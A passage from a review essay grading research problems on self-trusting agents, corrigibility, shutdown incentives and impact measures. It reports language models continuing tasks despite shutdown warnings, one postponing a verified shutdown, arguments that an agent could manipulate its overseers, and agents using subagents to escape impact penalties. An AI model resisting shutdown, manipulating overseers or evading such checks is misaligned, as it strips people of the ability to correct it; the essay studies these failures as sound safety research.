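The usual proof of Löb's theorem needs a sentence that refers to itself, but this proof doesn't. To apply the lemma, let *x* be "both programs cooperate". Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. The lemma's assumption then holds, so both programs cooperate. This may lead to more robust forms of cooperation, but it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because PA still can't prove that everything it proves is true.

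### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

A property of an agent **tiles** if agents with that property have no motive to change it when they can modify themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several tiling theorems for updateless agents.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem assumes that only an agent's outward behavior affects the result. Under that assumption, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron does no better than one that only pretends to and then behaves as the rewired robot would. So an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. But as they admit, this agent has made all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

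A more realistic agent decides on one response at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, the expected value of pressing red is 0.8 × $5 = $4, and that of pressing green is 0.2 × $10 = $2. It chooses red, although pressing green twice would have earned more. Such an agent could have a reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude these cases.

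The strongest theorem in the paper does this with five assumptions:

- Each modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as already having that response in one's policy.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together.
- The agent knows its own decision rule, though not which choices the rule will produce.
- The agent expects its future choice to be worth at least as much as the best option.

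The last assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption. If the other assumptions hold and the agent undervalues its future choice by at most 0.02, no modification can look more than 0.02 better than the best alternative. The paper then uses the learning agents of Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer to show that, under further conditions, the average error can shrink to zero. In one version, the agent has to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, though less and less often.

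Even if the average error is small, the error on a single irreversible modification could be large. The theorem also still applies only when an agent modifies one response and keeps the same system of beliefs. How to extend it to a successor with its own beliefs is an open question, and this case matters most for a redesigned AI system.

Demski has since moved closer to that case. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, he now gives decision theory a lower priority and studies when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress. *What Comes With Cheap Math* describes this work, a 2026 collaboration with Anson Berns. They take their standard of trust from *Deference Done Better* (2021). Under that standard, deferring to an expert means preferring to use the expert's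 opinions instead of your own, whatever the decision. Unlike some older standards, it works for experts who are unsure whether they deserve deference.

Demski and Berns did most of the mathematics with Anthropic's model Claude and had it check the proofs in Lean. Several times, they found large gaps between the claims in the explanations and what Lean had verified. At that stage Demski had not read the formal theorem statements, so there may be more such gaps. The model of trust is also simplified. For example, it ignores self-fulfilling predictions, though an AI system could easily make its own forecasts come true through its advice.

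### Tests instead of proofs

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the **Gödel machine**, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected reward. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys current AI systems, which can change their own trained model and the prompts, memory, tools and control code around it. These systems generally keep a change because of feedback or test results, without proving that it is an improvement.

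Ren and colleagues recommend treating a self-improving system as untrusted code. Before any change to its structure becomes permanent, the system should pass checks that it still works, stays within its permissions and can cope with random disturbances. Developers should test it on tasks that weren't part of its self-improvement, and track tasks it once solved but now fails. They should also separate the evaluator from the system that proposes changes, because a system in both roles can confirm its own mistakes. A bad prompt is easy to reverse, but a fault in the model's parameters can be very hard to trace.

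Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automated check can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses an update that runs the check on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the check accepts it and the right answer if the check rejects it. A check that accepts only changes with proofs can avoid bad updates, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

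Time limits prevent this trick, because the check takes longer to run than the time it allows each candidate. But then a series of accepted changes can make a system worse. Moser and colleagues give an example that, with ten tasks, works as follows:

| Accepted updates | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks failed | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
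| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update raises the test score but lowers the number of tasks the system can solve. This can happen without anyone cheating. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

### Do the entries still matter?

The case against them is that AI developers don't need their systems to prove anything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* noted in 2014 that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. A company can test a new model, release it gradually and withdraw it if something goes wrong, without proving that its own reasoning is sound. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* also suggested concentrating on systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed, even if what they learn becomes very powerful. Demski replied that if we don't understand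 the algorithm, we can't rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement.

This case is fairly strong against the Löbian obstacle as an engineering problem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges the obstacle, then settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The case against Vingean reflection is much weaker, because the entry for Vingean reflection doesn't mention proof. A tester has to infer how a successor will behave in situations the tests didn't cover, and a smarter successor may notice possibilities the tester missed. According to MATS, Demski thinks evidence from tests is less reliable here because intelligent agents can break otherwise robust patterns, often deliberately. Ren and colleagues recommend tests but still describe reasoning about more capable successors as a core challenge.

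### Grades

**Vingean reflection remains open.** A logical inductor's trust in its later beliefs is an example of a reasoner deferring to a better-informed one without predicting its conclusions. But the problem is to reason reliably about smarter agents, which also take actions. The best theorem about actions covers only successors that differ from their parents in a single response. Work on the original question continues, although at the time of writing *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski knew of no other earlier tiling researcher who was still working on it.

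**The Löbian obstacle is partly solved.** Fallenstein's method lets an agent prove that successors with the same logic are safe, but only for some kinds of goal. Logical inductors avoid the paradoxes and come to trust their own later beliefs, but this trust doesn't extend to a successor's actions. The move from proofs to probabilities doesn't change the problem's status to "reformulated", because Soares and Fallenstein asked for "very high confidence" and didn't require a proof.

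## Corrigibility: an agent that accepts correction and shutdown

An agent could have good reasons to trust its successors and still give them a mistaken goal. Its makers would then want to correct the goal. But almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist, because it will achieve less of that goal if someone changes the goal or switches the agent off.

Three entries are about this problem. **Corrigibility** (how an agent should reason if it may be flawed) and **utility indifference** (what utility function would let people switch an agent's preferences) are from 2014, and **averting instrumental incentives** is from 2016.

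### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. Its programmers have one utility function for normal operation, $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent meets five demands:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
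2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any successors or helpers it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as a simple model of corrigibility, which they took to also include not deceiving the programmers and repairing broken safety measures. They didn't expect anyone to fit such a button to a real system.

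*Corrigibility* rejects the obvious fix of penalizing deception, because an agent with a reason to deceive people would look for ways to do it that the penalty's definition of "deception" didn't cover. The paper compares this fix to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, when the solution is to redesign the toaster.

### Paying the agent not to care

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed utility indifference in 2010. According to LessWrong's *utility indifference*, this was the first technical proposal for any part of corrigibility.

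Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to an agent, shutting down is worth 1, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If the agent can disable the button by giving up 1 unit of value, doing so is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button.

Adding a compensation of 9 to the value of shutting down makes both outcomes worth 10, so the agent gets 10 by leaving the button alone and only 9 by disabling it. The amount has to be right, because with a compensation of 12, shutdown would be worth 13, and the agent would do better by giving up 1 to get the button pressed (12) than by leaving it to chance (11.5).

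In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the compensation for each action *a* is

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a]$$

With this term, the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down when someone does, and it won't give up any value merely to change the chance that someone presses it. But the same formula causes three problems.

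The agent has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. If a wire breaks and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent gets 9.9 by repairing it and 10 by ignoring it.

**The agent has no reason to build helpers that obey the shutdown button.** Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and including a stop command lowers its utility by 0.1. Without the command, the machinery would keep running after the button is pressed, an outcome worth −1,000 under $U_S$.

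| Software | Value if nobody presses | Value of shutdown before compensation | Compensation | Value of shutdown after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop command | 9.9 | 1 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Without one | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The compensation cancels the damage, however large, so the agent leaves out the stop command to save 0.1.

**The agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button.** Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then go unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The compensation makes a shutdown worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so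 that people would shut it down.

Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with helpers, but the agent still takes bad gambles. Soares and colleagues thought a better account of counterfactuals might fix the coin example. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues drew three requirements from these failures. The agent should have no incentive to cause or prevent a change of objective, an incentive to keep such changes possible, and reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect them. They knew of no solution that met all three.

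### How general is the incentive to resist?

Alexander Turner and four co-authors proved the best-known power-seeking theorem in 2021. It shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or continue to any of three other final states. If the four rewards are random draws from the same distribution, shutting down is best only a quarter of the time, and with 99 other states this falls to 1%.

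Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. When one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, its reward for being shut down can be swapped with its reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. Shutdown is then no longer the best choice for an agent that cares enough about the future. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of reward functions that favour shutdown.

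In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because it implies that an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Real systems learn general features, such as theft, that carry over to new cases. Turner has also warned against assuming that trained systems try to maximize reward. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad adds that an agent can find something useful for most of its goals without pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people, but few rob banks, because they also care about things a robbery would damage.

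Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem assumes an agent that has transitive preferences, plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and cares about tampering with the shutdown button only for its results. It also assumes three more technical conditions. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. The theorem doesn't depend on how likely different goals are.

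Thorstad objects that a request to shut down changes the situation. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. This is a good reply to the claim that capable agents will generally resist shutdown in an emergency. It helps less with the 2014 entry, because a flawed agent may also be wrong about how much people's wishes matter.

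### An agent that is unsure what people want

The **off-switch game**, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors described in 2017, makes Thorstad's point precise. A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to either approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. If the person always makes the choice that is better for them, waiting is never worse for the robot's goal than its other options.

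Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person will block the action if it is bad.

The result depends on the robot's doubt and the person's judgement. If the person chooses wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting instead of deferring. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, that threshold falls to 1%. A robot that becomes confident in a mistaken goal will therefore stop deferring when people most need to correct it. Soares and colleagues gave the example of a system whose programmers defined its goal as whatever gives people the most internal satisfaction. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from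 drugging people.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley himself proposes dropping ordinary utility theory's assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. His agents have preferences only between futures of the same length, a condition called **POST** (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories). Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent, because a small bonus can turn indifference into a preference. For example, someone choosing between two very different careers may have no preference, and still have none after one employer offers an extra dollar.

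Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, a POST agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose its work is worth 5 if it shuts down early and 10 if it runs to the end. Disabling the button would lower these values to 4 and 9. The agent compares 4 with 5 and 9 with 10, so it leaves the button alone, even if disabling it would make a long run far more likely.

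In 2026, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay the end of the game. The training reward encouraged them to vary the length of their games. They learned to choose between the available lengths nearly at random and to collect close to the maximum possible coins for each length.

Thorstad objects that this can forfeit large gains. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100, a fully neutral agent plays each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid in an agent that doesn't try to prolong its own operation. POST also leaves one of the old problems unsolved, because the agent has no reason to give anything up to repair a broken button when the repair changes only how likely each length is.

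*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) takes the opposite approach and gives the system the goal of being shut down. This conflicts with the third demand because the system might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein argues that designers can overcome this problem.

### Ranked values and causal diagrams

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five values in a fixed order of importance:

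1. Wait for a person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Each value has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that the task can never outweigh the safety values. For example, suppose waiting scores +1 and not waiting scores −1, with a weight of 1,000, while the task scores between −10 and 10, with a weight of 1. Acting without approval then loses 2,000 points and can gain at most 20 from the task. Nayebi proves that in a single-round version of the off-switch game, every optimal agent of this kind waits, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements, and then does the task as well as it can. This holds even if the person makes mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop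 whose value doesn't depend on the task.

The proof for longer tasks is much weaker than it looks. It covers agents that learn the five values with small errors and requires them to copy the values into any successors. It also assumes that an agent loses more by breaking one of the safety rules than it could ever gain later. Under Nayebi's conditions on the weights, that assumption can hold only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Useful agents have to plan much further ahead than that. The definition of truthfulness is also narrow, since carefully selected true statements can still mislead someone.

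Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that someone may have tampered with, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others have studied incentives with **causal influence diagrams**. These are graphs with arrows from an agent's decisions, through events in the world, to the things it values. In the simplest diagrams, an agent can have an incentive to control a button only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through the button, to its utility. In 2023, Carey and Everitt proved that people do at least as well with an agent as they would without one if three conditions hold:

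- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down when told to.
- **Vigilance:** the person tells it to whenever shutdown has the higher expected value, given what they have seen and heard.
- **Caution:** shutting down at the start would not be harmful.

Vigilance is the difficult condition, because the person must draw the right conclusions from everything the agent does and says, and the agent may be much smarter than they are. If the person isn't vigilant, even an obedient agent can do a lot of harm before anyone tells it to stop.

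### Would a benevolent agent respect a veto?

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a correct concern for human welfare would not make an agent accept oversight. If an agent sees no benefit in being corrected, the chance that people will intervene is only a drawback. An agent whose goal is human welfare can't remove that drawback by getting rid of humanity. But it could manipulate the few people who can switch it off, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total.

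For example, suppose the goal loses 1% of its possible value to the risk of an intervention, and the agent could recover all of that loss by manipulating the overseers. Under Clark's simplest assumptions, the harm to the overseers would deter the agent only if they made up at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people.

Clark accepts several exceptions. The argument fails if the agent's values forbid manipulation outright, if losing control of AI harms everyone, not only the overseers, or if the agent expects oversight to catch its mistakes. The argument also doesn't apply to POST agents, since it assumes complete preferences. Thorstad's cooperative agent, which treats an urgent request as evidence of danger, is one of these exceptions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which kind of agent developers will build. Clark admits it is unclear how common confident agents will be.

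### Experiments on language models

Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

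An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought unclear instructions caused the resistance. When they told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, the models stopped resisting entirely. The models also didn't resist when told that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system. This is good evidence that they were trying to finish their task rather than survive. It is only partly reassuring, because people often give unclear instructions.

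In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to a request to stop when they can check who sent it. They inserted the request into recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks. The model could then stop, postpone, refuse, or first verify a digital signature from its trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials with seven models, the overall failure rates on three sets of tasks were 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6%.

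The next table covers the command-line tasks, the set with the highest rate. In a separate test, the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in files and other data that the models read while working. The right response to these requests was to continue the task.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
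| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is sensible suspicion, because a model that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. But in recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure. In one trial, Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

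These tests cover little beyond the first of the five demands. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score.

### Asking for acceptance in words

Developers now also state in writing that their models should accept oversight. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its rules for models in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The rules are based on faithfulness to human intent, and under them models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's boundaries and subject to human oversight.

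Training a model on such rules can affect what it does, and the low failure rates above are encouraging. It might even produce the kind of reasoning that Soares and colleagues wanted but couldn't formalize, in which a system lets people correct it because it understands that it may be flawed. But good behaviour in tests doesn't establish that the model reasons this way, since a model that has never had much to gain from resisting could have the same low failure rates. Training also doesn't provide a theory that predicts what a more capable system would do if it could influence whether people ask it to stop.

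### Grades

**Corrigibility is still an open problem.** The off-switch game models an agent that knows its goal is incomplete but doesn't allow for a flaw in how it learns that goal. Soares and Fallenstein had already rejected uncertainty about values as a full solution for this reason. Nayebi's ranking makes an agent defer without reasoning about its own flaws, and the proof for longer tasks covers only extremely short-sighted agents.

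**Utility indifference is partly solved.** Compensation makes an agent switch utility functions on demand and removes any reason to give something up just to change the chance of a button press. The coin example shows that the agent can still have a reason to cause a press. The broken wire doesn't count against this grade because the 2014 entry, unlike Arbital's *Utility indifference*, doesn't require the agent to want to preserve the switch. POST can't complete the solution because the entry specifies a utility function, and no single utility function can represent incomplete preferences.

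**Averting instrumental incentives is still an open problem.** Taylor and colleagues wanted systems, including ones far more capable than today's, that robustly lack incentives to deceive people or acquire resources. No existing method achieves this, although POST training removes one instrumental incentive in grid worlds, and today's language models usually stop when a verified operator asks.

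## Low impact and mild optimization: systems that do not do too much

Three entries are about limiting the damage that even an obedient agent could do before anyone stops it. **Domesticity** (2014) and its 2016 counterpart, **impact measures**, are about giving an agent an incentive to change little beyond what its task requires. **Mild optimization** (2016) is about designing agents that stop once they have done a task well enough.

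Taylor and colleagues use the example of a system that builds a house for a homeless family. It shouldn't strip nearby houses for materials. Designers could penalize that directly, but they can't list every such side effect in advance. A penalty on all change would cover the side effects they missed, but it would also penalize the family's better life in the new house. The system could then improve its score by building the house and keeping the family out.

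Taylor and colleagues suggested sorting a system's effects by their causes. If a system builds a house, the effects of the finished house are usually intended, and other effects usually aren't. But a badly built house might later collapse, which would be an unintended effect of the house, and buying materials is acceptable even though the finished house doesn't cause it.

### Distance from a world without the agent

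An impact penalty needs a *baseline*, meaning a world to compare the actual one with, and a measure of the distance between the two. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where *u* is the value of the task, *R* is the penalty and μ is its weight. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never starts running. To give that world a real probability, they send the "on" signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The AI then compares its forecasts for the case where the signal arrives (*X*) and the case where it fails (¬*X*).

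Any action rearranges atoms, so they describe the world by up to billions of larger-scale quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is the full list of values, one possible penalty is

$$R = \max_v \big|P(V = v \mid X) - P(V = v \mid \neg X)\big|$$

A useful impact measure needs some information about what people care about to track the right quantities. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss an AI whose work slightly unbalances the Earth and so shifts the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing all humans would be trivial compared with that shift.

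Choosing μ is also risky. Designers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might take the AI past the safe range. There might not be a safe range, since news alone that the AI had acted could influence economic policy or later AI research.

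### Measuring lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the options that an agent removes. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, a little less for each step needed, and 0 if *y* is out of reach. If *s* is the actual state and *b* is the baseline state, the **relative reachability** penalty is

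$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(0,\ r(b, y) - r(s, y)\big)$$

For example, a room with two vases has four states, since each vase is either whole or broken. If we ignore the number of steps, breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would get no further penalty for breaking the other.

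**Attainable utility preservation**, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the most reward the agent could get for goal *i* after taking action *a*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

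Suppose that after doing nothing, an agent could get 10, 10 and 20 for three auxiliary goals. If it pushes a crate into a corner where it gets stuck, these values become 10, 4 and 17. The changes add up to 9 out of 40, so with λ at 0.67 the agent's reward falls by about 0.15. If it pushes the crate somewhere recoverable, the changes might add up to only 1, and its reward would fall by about 0.02.

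The auxiliary goals don't need to include what the designers actually want, because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. The penalty also counts increases in the agent's ability to achieve these goals, which discourages it from gaining power or disabling its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing increases can also discourage desirable changes.

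### Results in test worlds

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small grid worlds, in each of which the agent could cause a particular side effect, such as trapping a crate or bumping into a person. An agent with attainable utility preservation, a perfect model of the world and a nine-step planning horizon passed all five tests. An agent with no penalty failed three, and one with relative reachability failed two. A version of attainable utility preservation that learned without a model still disabled its off switch, because it compared outcomes only one step ahead.

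In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to much larger worlds, taken from *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment based on the Game of Life. The agent earned reward for building or removing patterns of cells. The researchers measured its side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the pattern that would have developed without the agent. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a program generated from random exploration.

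| Task | Side effects, compared with an unpenalized agent | Reward, compared with an unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a penalty with no information about green cells. A cruder penalty on every changed cell led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks, but that agent usually earned nothing when new cells appeared at random. The penalty's weight, λ, was still a problem, because Turner and colleagues' agent stopped moving when they raised it far enough. They also couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one.

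### Baselines, bystanders and subagents

Each common baseline gives the agent a bad incentive in some situation. The first two cases below come from experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, and the third is their thought experiment.

| Baseline | Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | A conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. | It takes the sushi off the belt, because nobody can undo a meal. |
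| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. | It saves the vase, collects the reward, and puts the vase back to break. |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent is driving on a winding road. | It can spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because doing nothing would crash the car anyway. |

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) addresses the sushi problem by rewarding the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, compared with what a baseline policy would have left possible. It proves that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere. The paper leaves the choice of baseline policy to later work.

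The third baseline has a more serious weakness. A robot can build a second robot, release it, and then do nothing. The first robot's penalty is zero from then on, whatever the second robot does. *Stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* concludes that such a subagent "completely undermines" every impact measure with this baseline. Building the second robot could still incur a penalty, but the first robot can program it to leave the first robot's own options unchanged while it is being released.

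According to Naiff and Goel, an agent can use a subagent to avoid penalties for gaining abilities, but not penalties for losing them. The penalties count only what the original agent can do, so an independent helper's power is left out. This matters little for a robot in a grid world, but a capable AI system could easily create such a helper by starting another program.

### Work since the early 2020s

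Some researchers doubted this approach early on. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka, who supported a grant to Turner but thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment.

Work has continued, however. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators, and compared each action's scores with those of a cautious default action. They also adjust the penalty's weight automatically:

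$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed at step *t*, α is the acceptable average harm and η sets the size of the adjustments. If both α and η are 0.1, a violation with a harm of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and a safe action lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level on average when one action in ten is a violation.

In a text adventure with labels for unethical actions, an unconstrained model committed violations in 21.5% of steps and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the violation rate fell to 10.9% and the average reward to 49.0. The method is a practical way to choose the weight, but only where mistakes are survivable, because the weight rises after harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

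### Choosing from the best 1%

A powerful optimizer might also satisfy an impact penalty in a perverse way. Taylor and colleagues imagined one that uses every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing its work. They wanted systems that don't optimize so hard.

Bostrom suggested that an agent should accept any plan that is good enough. But if the agent has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the target.

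In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed **quantilizers**, which choose at random from the best fraction *q* of actions, as measured by a *base distribution*. This could be, for example, the range of things a person might do in the same situation. Let *p*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its harm, which is never negative. Keeping only the best fraction *q* and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 multiplies each one by at most 1/*q*. If *Q* is the quantilizer's distribution, then

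$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

If the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.001, a quantilizer that samples from the best 1% of actions has an expected harm of at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The expected harm reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are in the best 1%. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

The difficulty is finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose best 1% of actions usually complete the task. If only one action in a million completes it, *q* must be about one in a million, and the bound rises to 1,000. The bound also weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps at 1% each, the probability of a harmful sequence could grow by a factor of $100^{10}$, so the agent should quantilize over whole plans.

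### Staying close to a starting model

Language models have made suitable base distributions easier to find, since a model trained on human text often produces a good answer within a hundred attempts. Picking the best of 100 samples has the same bound on expected harm as a 1% quantilizer. The chosen answer can't be more harmful than all 100 combined, so if each sample has an expected harm of 0.001, the bound is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

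Developers also commonly train a language model to score well with a **reward model**, a network that predicts people's ratings, while penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting distribution *p*. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(Q \,\|\, p) = \sum_a Q(a) \log \frac{Q(a)}{p(a)}$$

For a quantilizer, the ratio inside the logarithm is never more than 1/*q*, so the divergence is at most log(1/*q*). When *q* is 1%, this bound is about 4.6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

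But limiting the divergence to 4.6 nats doesn't make a model as safe as a 1% quantilizer, because the divergence is only an average. Suppose a harmful action has a base probability of one in a million. The quantilizer would take it at most once in 10,000 tries, but a model with a divergence of 4.6 nats could take it about 38% of the time.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a model optimizes an imperfect reward too hard. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. As they optimized a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept improving, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. In their reinforcement learning experiments, penalizing the language model for diverging from its initial version had no measurable benefit over stopping training at the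 same divergence.

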